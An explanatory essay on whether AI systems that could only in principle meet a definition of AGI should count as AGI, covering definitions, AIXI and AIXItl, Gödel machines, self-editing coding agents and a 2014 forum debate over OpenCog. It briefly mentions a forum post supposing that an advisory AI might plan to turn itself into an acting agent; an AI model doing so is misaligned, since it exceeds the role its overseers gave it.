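# Should an AI system that could only in principle meet a definition of artificial general intelligence be counted as one?

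## What it means to count a system as AGI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a wide range of problems, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess or only diagnoses illness. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform across it, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that no definition is generally accepted.

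People also disagree about what it takes to satisfy a definition once one has been chosen. Some call a system AGI because of its architecture, the plan of its parts and how they work together. They argue that this plan should let the system meet the definition, although nobody has shown it doing so. The question came up in a 2014 online argument over OpenCog, an unfinished open-source architecture, and again when the company Integral AI announced an "AGI-capable" model.

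### The definition and its parts

The field took its name from the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel describe their goal as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths ...". A system could meet one of these three requirements (breadth, autonomy and an inner life) without meeting the others.

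Pennachin and Goertzel develop the idea of breadth furthest. A general system, in their view, should solve problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a human can. It should learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at unfamiliar types of problem as it meets more of them. It will probably also have some specialities, which it should be able to combine with its general ability. Much of this depends on learning. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi by breaking a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with each. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these were general problems, because the program learned nothing. Later writers have argued over whether breadth comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks,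 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted systems into "narrow" and "general", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replied with a scale of five levels.

Pennachin and Goertzel never define self-control, but their remarks on older projects suggest what they mean. They describe Soar, Newell's attempt at a unified model of cognition, as a disembodied problem-solving tool without real autonomy or self-understanding. In their view, Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, had no systematic programme for building an autonomous intelligence. A program that waits for a problem, solves it and stops would seem to lack sufficient self-control, though they give no threshold.

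The requirement of an inner life is much harder to apply. Elsewhere in the chapter Pennachin and Goertzel endorse definitions that leave a system's internals open, because intelligence is about "what, not how". Tests of behaviour can reveal a system's strengths, weaknesses and predispositions, but cannot by themselves establish that it has worries or feelings, unless those words mean only internal states that steer what it does. Later definitions mostly drop the requirement. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) keeps some autonomy and requires adaptive systems with the cognitive abilities typical of humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, requires only that a system match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It seems sensible to read the clause about feelings as a description of what the editors hoped to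 build. As a strict condition, it would exclude every system tested so far, since nobody has established that any of them has feelings.

### How "general" came to mean "human-level"

By the late 1990s, much of the field was working on single tasks such as chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that frustrated researchers used the term "AGI" to get back to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considers the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else's work was frivolous.

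The term "AGI" was chosen fairly casually. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Pennachin were editing their book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers also used it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

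Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off. Gubrud already defined AGI by comparison with humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints his definition, under which advanced AGI rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

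Generality and human level are separate properties. *Essentials of general intelligence*, on The Kurzweil Library, places generality on a continuum from hard-wired responses through a dog's flexible learning to human learning, so a system could be fairly general at an animal's level. Pennachin and Goertzel concede that human intelligence "is not all that general". For instance, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do far better when the same task is presented as a familiar social situation.

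People are the one example of broad intelligence that everybody can point to, and even writers who disliked the comparison kept making it. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) complained that "human level AI" set the goal too low and was poorly defined for a radically non-human mind, but he later predicted a renaissance of "AGI, or human level intelligence research" in the same talk. He was also one of the twelve signatories of *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap for the field that gave the goal as the "development and demonstration" of systems with the broad intelligence found in humans.

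Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that human-level AI and AGI cannot be equivalent because humans are not general intelligences. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "human-level" as a sociological comparison, since people differ too much in education, culture and tools for "human" to be a fixed reference point. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, proposed the term "human-capable" instead, for a system at least as able as people in every major respect and perhaps far more able in some.

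Confusing "general" with "human-level" matters for systems that exist mainly as designs. A design can support the claim that a system is general by showing a mechanism that is not confined to any one domain. The claim that a system is human-level is about how much ability it has, which somebody has to measure. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes the related point that a "human-like" system, meaning one that works the way people do, may still perform well below human level.

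Even "general" has no single meaning. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, distinguishes four:

- The system can solve all problems. Wang calls this naive and says that no AGI project has proposed it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) invokes the "No Free Lunch" theorem against such ambitions, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. The theorem leaves room for a system that is merely adequate at a great many.
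- It can solve all the problems that humans can solve. This is the common reading today, and the one on which large language models look like the right path.
- It can solve all computable problems. On roughly this reading people count AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that makes the best possible decisions in an unknown environment.
- It can *try* to solve any problem that it can represent. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, qualifies on this reading, which says little about how often the attempts succeed.

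Wang also quotes his 2007 statement with Goertzel that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Because this definition refers to potential, a system can seem to qualify before it has solved anything.

### What the founding book claimed for its own projects

Even with that latitude, Pennachin and Goertzel write that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms", though several had proved useful in specialised domains. Most of the projects were at an early stage of engineering, and some were "still in the design phase". They present the book as a discussion of promising approaches, not successfully demonstrated ones. They add that the approaches contradicted one another so much that a good percentage of the contributors had to be significantly wrong.

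Novamente's developers reserved the term "autonomous AGI system" for what they would have after finishing the engineering and teaching the program interactively. The design combined probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary programming and several other methods in one architecture. It was complete on paper, and about 25% of the implementation existed. A startup called Biomind was using that portion for a narrow task, analysing genetic data.

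So the founding text already distinguished approaches from achievements, though not perfectly. Pennachin and Goertzel rank AIXI and a bounded variant, AIXItl, as the most intelligent programs in the book by the criterion of achieving complex goals in complex environments. This puts the two ahead of every program in the book that actually ran, even though AIXI may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. Pennachin and Goertzel therefore introduce another measure, "efficient intelligence", which is the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources, and neither program ranks first on it.

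### Five stages

Wang divides an AGI project into a theory in ordinary language, a model in symbols or mathematics, and an implementation on a computer. Splitting the implementation by progress gives five stages. All but the last example below come from Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter and describe the projects as they stood when it was written.

| Stage | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A theory of what intelligence consists of | Eliezer Yudkowsky's "deliberative general intelligence", which builds up from code through concepts to deliberation |
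| Specification | A full description of the parts and how they work | AIXI; the complete Novamente design |
| Partial build | Code for some of the parts | Novamente, about 25% complete |
| Working system | A program that runs as its designers intended | Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS, which solved the Towers of Hanoi |
| Tested system | Results against a stated criterion for AGI | GPT-5, with an AGI score of 57% in *A Definition of AGI* |

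A system can be tested against a definition of AGI without meeting it. Hendrycks's team divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and adapted human psychological tests to each. Fortune (2026) describes this work as one of several recent attempts to measure intelligence more rigorously. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with a critical weakness in long-term memory storage. The figures date from October 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

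AGI researchers spend so long on specifications because their projects often start from a blueprint of the whole system, whereas conventional projects start from a particular problem, as Wang and Goertzel explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection. Most researchers in the field believe that combining special-purpose programs will not produce a general one. The drawback of starting from a blueprint is that a project can run for years before there is a whole system to test.

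Progress through the stages is also uneven. Adams and colleagues repeat a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest while still meeting the first ones. Laird and Wray list twelve requirements, including that new tasks need no reprogramming. A Novamente with a quarter of its code was therefore not measurably a quarter of the way to AGI. In 2014, Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* still described the field's complex architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) suggests why that was hard to fix. It is fairly easy to say what would prove full human-level AGI, such as a robot graduating from university, but measures of partial progress remain controversial.

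### Three cases under one phrase

People who call a system "conceptually capable" of AGI may have any of three situations in mind, and each lacks something different.

*An unbuilt design* has no working system, as was the case with Yudkowsky's theory and the missing three quarters of Novamente. Calling such a design capable means predicting that engineers can build the parts, that each part will work as described, and that the parts will work together. Pennachin and Goertzel's experience is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. When they tried to integrate ideas from different branches of AI, they found that most of the ideas needed to be "reinvented" along the way, and they expected many more changes to the design during construction.

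*A running system that would succeed only with unlimited resources* is a different case, because the program exists. OOPS lists all possible programs, gives each a probability, and runs them in turns, one step at a time. It also keeps its solutions to earlier tasks for reuse. This is a form of universal search, which would eventually reach any program, including a generally intelligent one if one exists. The results on the Towers of Hanoi show that the method works on a small problem. Pennachin and Goertzel call the step from there to human scale "a huge task", and simple arithmetic supports this, since there are about 10^301 different strings of 1,000 bits, the size of a line or two of text. A proof can establish what such a search would eventually find, but it doesn't make the search faster.

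AIXI fits neither description neatly. Like the searcher, it lacks resources, but it is also incomputable, so no program can calculate its choices exactly, however long it runs. AIXI can therefore be specified but never built. AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, is computable but far too slow to be a good way of building an AGI.

*A working system whose abilities nobody has tried* lacks only evidence of how general it is. It runs on existing hardware, and testing it on a sufficiently varied set of problems would provide that evidence. The risk is that people infer generality from a few successes. Wang warns that people often claim a system has some capability after seeing one instance of it. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, and *Pathways to AGI* reports that she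 supported this by observing that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. That is strong evidence about coding, but a claim of generality needs results from other domains.

People give four main answers to this question. Some say a theoretical design can qualify if a proof or a good argument shows what a system built to it would do. Others count a weak system as AGI if it works in a general way, even where it performs poorly. Morris and colleagues, who grade systems by what they can be seen to do, hold that only demonstrated performance counts. The fourth answer, which draws on the argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, is that nothing important should depend on the label.

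## The view that a theoretical design can already qualify

On this view, a design can count as an AGI before anyone builds it, provided that somebody has proved enough about it. Most definitions concern how well a system would do across a wide range of problems. A test measures this only for the problems it includes, while a proof can cover every problem in a class, including problems that nobody has thought of yet. People already trust proofs in this way elsewhere. If a sorting algorithm has been proved correct, nobody needs to run it to know that it will sort a list no computer has ever sorted. Similarly, if someone could prove that an agent does as well as possible in every environment, running the agent would add little to what people know about its generality.

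Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has a good answer to the objection that a proof assuming unlimited computing power is worthless because such power makes every problem easy. Unlimited power does make chess trivial, because a program can search every line of play. But it doesn't make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the program has to solve. Hutter offers AIXI as that missing statement. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper on a programming language, even calls AIXI "the only formal description of artificial general intelligence that exists".

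### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI runs for *m* cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this scheme, because whoever sets up the environment decides what earns a reward.

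If an agent knew how its environment worked, it could calculate the best action by looking ahead. AIXI lacks that knowledge, so it considers every program that could be producing what it observes. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program weighs 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. AIXI discards any program whose output contradicts its experience.

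Suppose that only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Under the shorter program, pressing the left-hand button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right-hand button gives nothing. Under the longer program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and presses left. If no reward comes, AIXI rules out the shorter program and presses right from then on. If the reward for pressing right under the longer program were 10, AIXI would try that button first, because a 20% chance of 10 has a higher expected reward than an 80% chance of 1.

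The full rule extends this calculation to the end of the agent's life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward of the cycle in the subscript.
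- *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Here it runs *q* on the agent's actions.
- The condition under the last sum selects the programs that output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to those actions.
- Each of the other sums runs over everything the agent might perceive in one cycle, each "max" picks the best action for a cycle, and "arg max" returns the action itself instead of its value.

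The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives the weight of one possible future, and the square brackets give the reward the agent would collect in it. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the environment might do, assuming the agent makes its best move at every later step.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned the same ideas into a score. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the formal version:

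$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far, and ν is an environment. *V* is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *w* is typically 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The measure adds up such results over infinitely many environments, so an agent that excels at only one game scores poorly.

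AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by construction, because the score and the agent use the same weighted average. The score therefore does not give the argument the proof it needs. Hutter was aware of this gap. He had defined a closely related ranking of agents, and wrote that proving it reliably orders them by intelligence would establish AIXI's optimality. He believed the ranking was reliable but did not prove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weighting itself, because it welcomes the emphasis on many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Experiments cannot easily settle the matter, because a computer can only approach the score in the limit. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the score is not straightforward.

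### What Hutter claimed

Hutter's claims were more careful than later summaries suggest. In 2003 he wrote that there were "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His main claim was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", by which he meant that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He measured speed in cycles of interaction and ignored computing time. He had proved that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

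Hutter also showed why a much stronger result could not hold. In one of his examples, the agent's first action leads to maximum reward forever in one of two possible worlds and to zero reward forever in the other. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot do well in both. Any claim that AIXI solves "all" problems must therefore exclude such problems, which no agent could reliably solve.

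By 2012 Hutter was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He did not say in either paper that a working AGI existed. In the earlier one he wrote that AIXI cannot be implemented because it is incomputable, and in the later one he still treated AGI as a goal, though with "new hope" of reaching it.

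### AIXItl and the price of one action

AIXItl comes closer to being a machine. Hutter designed it to match every agent program that is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per cycle, so long as a short enough proof vouches for the program. Each program must output both an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It generates every string of a chosen length and keeps the strings that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own reward.
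2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. A program that takes longer than *t* steps gets an estimate of zero.
4. It carries out the action of the program with the highest estimate, receives the next observation and reward, and returns to the third step.

The proofs in the first step prevent a program from being selected because it overstates its expected reward. Hutter shows that the resulting agent is at least as good as any program within the limits, measured by the expected reward that a program can justify. He concludes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, though it may take longer by a very large constant factor. AIXItl is better evidence than AIXI for the view that a design can qualify, because it is an ordinary algorithm that a computer could run.

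Each action, however, takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l* computation steps. If programs are limited to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and a billion steps each, one action takes about 1.3 × 10^39 steps, because there are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. With a limit of 50 bits, about six characters, the same computer would need 13 days per action. Each further bit doubles the time, and any useful program would be far longer than 100 bits.

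The search for proofs adds on the order of *P*² · 2^*P* steps, where *P* is the length of the proofs in bits. Hutter expects *P* to be much larger than *l*. If *P* is 200, the search alone takes about 6 × 10^64 steps. He concluded that a direct implementation is possible "at best" for toy environments.

The guarantee also has a gap, because AIXItl would reject a program that acted very well but could not prove a good estimate of its reward. Hutter doubted that good decisions could be completely separate from their justification, but allowed that a program's justification might not translate into a usable estimate within a reasonable time. So for the theorem to show that AIXItl would be as intelligent as a person, there must be a program that is that intelligent and can also justify its decisions in the required form.

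### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objected that AIXItl can never improve its own search method, and so always suffers from the same enormous slowdown. He proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function, which specifies what counts as success.

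While the problem solver runs, the searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. Schmidhuber gives an example in which the proof would be short. The machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever earns a reward. It could prove that it is better to interrupt AIXItl's very long set-up phase, which earns nothing, and start pressing the lever.

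Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal, which follows from how he sets up the comparison. The option of leaving the current code in place includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better takes those later rewrites into account. The result holds relative to the axioms and the utility function, and a machine with limited resources can use only the improvements it can prove within those limits.

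Jürgen Schmidhuber presented the Gödel machine as the first class of "fully self-referential, self-improving, optimally efficient problem solvers" with a rigorous mathematical basis. He did not report a working one, and his conclusion leaves open which theorems a builder should add to the axioms to make the machine practical.

The theorem covers the changes a Gödel machine makes to itself and doesn't guarantee any minimum level of ability. A machine that starts with a poor problem solver and never finds a useful proof will stay poor at solving problems. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong about how people improve software, because programmers seldom prove that a change will help. They try it and keep it if the results are better. A machine limited to provable improvements could not make most of the changes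 that programmers make.

### What is wrong with AIXI as a proof of generality

The best-known objection to AIXI is that it is incomputable. A program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled, and Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow. Leike and Hutter weaken the objection by proving that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, for instance by storing its early actions in a table, though someone would still have to find out what those actions are.

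The same paper contains a more damaging result, which would apply even with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. AIXI's weights therefore depend on the choice of *U*, the reference machine. In 2003 Hutter wrote that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on this choice. The effect is small for pure prediction, because translating programs from one machine to another adds a fixed number of bits and so a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, because an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor observes what comes next even when its prediction was wrong.

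Their main example uses this difference. They construct a reference machine that gives great weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy. Once the agent departs from that policy, it never gets any reward again. If AIXI follows the policy, its observations fit this world as well as they fit the ordinary ones, so the weight on this world never falls.

Leike and Hutter use a small number ε to set the strength of the threat. With ε at 0.01, the threatening world keeps about 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it would actually bring the maximum reward. AIXI therefore stays with the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, a very low threshold, and never finds out that the threat was empty.

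The fixed policy can be a bad one. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI with this reference machine would also get a third right, while an agent that flipped a coin would get half. More generally, a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid" shows that an AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the Legg–Hutter measure. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost the maximum if the measure uses a reference machine chosen to favour it. If the agent's lifetime is finite, there is even a machine on which all policies are equally good, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

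Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this does not distinguish it from other agents either. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, so no policy can be better everywhere. Leike and Hutter conclude that every policy, including one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones.

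A defender of AIXI can reply that these reference machines are perverse and that nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with only a few extra bits, but this is a weak test. In the example with ε at 0.01, a program written for the ordinary machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the bad one. The translation in the other direction is also short if the fixed policy is simple. The test also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

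Another repair is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Over time, its average performance approaches the best available from its current situation, whichever reference machine is used. But an agent can meet that standard by walking into a trap and then behaving optimally inside it. BayesExp also has to explore even when it can predict that doing so will probably lose it a lot of reward.

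AIXI with a sensible reference machine might well perform superbly, and these results do not show otherwise. But "AIXI" names a family of agents that range from brilliant to hopeless, and the proofs apply to all of them alike. Leike and Hutter call AIXI "a relative theory of intelligence". To count AIXI as an AGI on the strength of a proof, one would have to specify the reference machine and prove something about that version. Nobody has yet done so in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

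### Approximations that run

Defenders of this view also argue that nobody needs to build the exact design. If programs built to approximate it work, they say, the design was right and only the engineering was missing.

The early evidence came from games. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) replaced AIXI's set of all programs with context trees, simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. Smaller trees get more weight, much as shorter programs do in AIXI. The agent samples possible futures at random instead of searching them exhaustively as AIXI does, using a method that had succeeded in computer Go. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought this finally answered the complaint that his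 work was only theory.

One agent learned several games from scratch, which was a real achievement, but the change of models removed the feature that made AIXI universal. For example, AIXI would soon learn to predict the binary digits of π, because a short program generates them. A context tree of limited depth cannot learn the sequence, however long it trains, because no fixed number of preceding digits determines the next one. The games show that this restricted class of models is useful, but they provide no evidence about problems outside it.

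According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel machine had no feasible implementation until powerful agents built on large language models arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help before making it, which they consider impossible to meet in practice. For example, a new tool that seems certain to help a coding agent may hinder it, depending on how the agent's underlying model was trained. Their system instead tries out each change and measures the result.

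The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on coding problems and keeps any version that still runs and can edit code, even if its score has fallen. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which involves fixing problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

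| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows matter most for generality, because the agents had not encountered those benchmarks during their evolution. Scores on both improved, which suggests that the changes did more than help the agents pass one test, although every benchmark in the table tests programming.

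Two comparison runs help explain the gains. When the original agent made all the changes and never improved itself, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine could have accepted such a setback only after proving that it would lead to better results later.

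Later systems have varied the method of selection and extended what an agent can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent and all its descendants are as a group. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, whereas Schmidhuber's design allowed every part to be changed. Hyperagents narrows that difference by making the modification procedure editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, this led to gains across several domains. Hyperagents also relies on tests instead of proofs.

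### Whose success is it?

An approximation can vindicate a design if it keeps the features that made the design general. Engineers accept a bridge that only approximates the ideal in their equations because they can calculate how much the imperfections weaken it. No similar calculation connects the Darwin Gödel Machine to Schmidhuber's theorem, which is about changes that come with a proof. The Darwin version makes its changes without proofs. Its successes support the broad idea that a program can improve itself by editing its own code, but not the theorem's guarantee, which was the reason for taking the original design seriously before anyone had built it.

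Much of the agent's performance also comes from its language model, which neither Hutter nor Schmidhuber designed. Zhang and colleagues kept the model frozen and changed only the software around it. The evolved agent solved 33.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The surrounding software clearly matters, since the starting agent solved only 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but so does a model that learned to program from large amounts of data. No one could have predicted the evolved agent's scores from the Gödel machine's design.

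Zhang and colleagues come close to the original kind of argument when they note that Python can express any computation, which gives their system "the potential to build any computable machine". The weak agent they began with has the same potential, as does any other program that can write and run Python. This does not show which machines the system will find, or how soon. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and ended at 50%. They themselves treat gains on benchmarks as "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development".

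## The view that a weak system of the right kind already counts

The proofs about AIXI concern how well an agent would perform. Some people think performance is the wrong thing to look at, because "AGI" names a kind of system rather than a level of skill. On this view, a system is an AGI if it can learn to deal with whatever problems it meets, even if it does badly at first. A champion chess program is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. Similarly, the first programmable computers were far slower than many of today's single-purpose chips, but people could use them for any calculation that fitted in their memory.

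Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, give the view a theoretical basis. They want a general account of intelligence that doesn't depend on the medium, with human and computer intelligence as special cases. They note that whenever a machine beats people at something, such as chess or a quiz show, people decide that the task didn't need intelligence after all. They think people are noticing a real difference between the winning program, which follows a fixed procedure, and a person, who solves the problem by combining many small steps chosen to suit the moment.

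### The argument on LessWrong

The bluntest statement of the view comes from a 2014 argument on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. It began in the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, a post about whether an AI built only to give advice might plan to turn itself into one that acts. The poster mentioned wanting to talk to AI and AGI designers, and a reader asked who these designers were, since an AGI "hasn't been publicly built yet". Another commenter replied that there were "a half-dozen AGI projects with working implementations", along with annual conferences and decades of literature.

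A further comment suggested that people were using the same terms to mean different things. "AGI project" could mean an actual AGI or a project that aimed at one, and "working implementation" could mean AGI itself or a milestone on the way. OpenCog's defender replied by defining AGI as "the ability to adapt to any new environment or task". By that definition, neither of two existing systems was an AGI. A Google program could form the concept of a cat from unlabelled images but couldn't vacuum, and a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, could map a flat and steer round a baby but couldn't find cats in videos.

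The defender argued that a program that could change its own source code was different, because even random mutation would eventually adapt it to any environment or goal. The defender called OpenCog "technically an AGI" because it already had an evolutionary search over programs. The rest of the planned architecture, CogPrime, would "merely" speed things up and make the system's thinking more humanlike. In the defender's view, the system did not have to be at human level, so long as it could reach that level with enough processing power and time.

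A critic objected that the claim about OpenCog was unsupported and didn't fit what people generally meant by AGI. The critic quoted Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and said nobody had implemented such an ability. The defender replied that Wikipedia's sentence described what a general intelligence can do, not what it is. The defender argued that OpenCog's search already made it universal, so the critics had to explain which tasks it couldn't accomplish.

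Someone then proposed entering OpenCog for a Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. The defender thought that a general intelligence might work so differently from a person that it would fail the test, and that fooling trained judges was probably harder than developing molecular nanotechnology. One critic complained that "general" now meant only "able to do whatever it can do".

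When a reader asked for the names of the working projects, the defender listed OpenCog, NARS, LIDA, Soar, ACT-R and MicroPsi. These were serious research projects, but the list doesn't support the claim very well. Wang quotes the developers of several of them, who describe AGI as something still to come. OpenCog's developers hypothesize that their design will produce human-level AGI once somebody has fully implemented it and tested it on a large enough network. The "ultimate goal" of NARS is a thinking machine. ACT-R works rather like a programming language. For each new task, such as the Towers of Hanoi or controlling an aircraft, researchers write a separate model and add their own assumptions. The researchers therefore do much of the adapting, so ACT-R seems to fail the defender's own definition.

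### How MOSES searches for programs

The search on which the defender relied is called MOSES, short for "meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search". Looks (2006), in *Competent Program Evolution*, designed it to learn programs with less help from people, who otherwise have to build a special representation for each type of problem by hand. It works roughly as follows:

1. Somebody, or another part of OpenCog, supplies a fitness function. This takes a program and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the program does the job.
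2. MOSES picks a fairly successful program from its collection. It stores each program as a tree, with operations such as "and" at the branches and inputs at the tips.
3. It makes random alterations to the tree and scores the results. A statistical model of what has worked so far guides the choice of alterations.
4. It adds good new programs to the collection and goes back to the second step.

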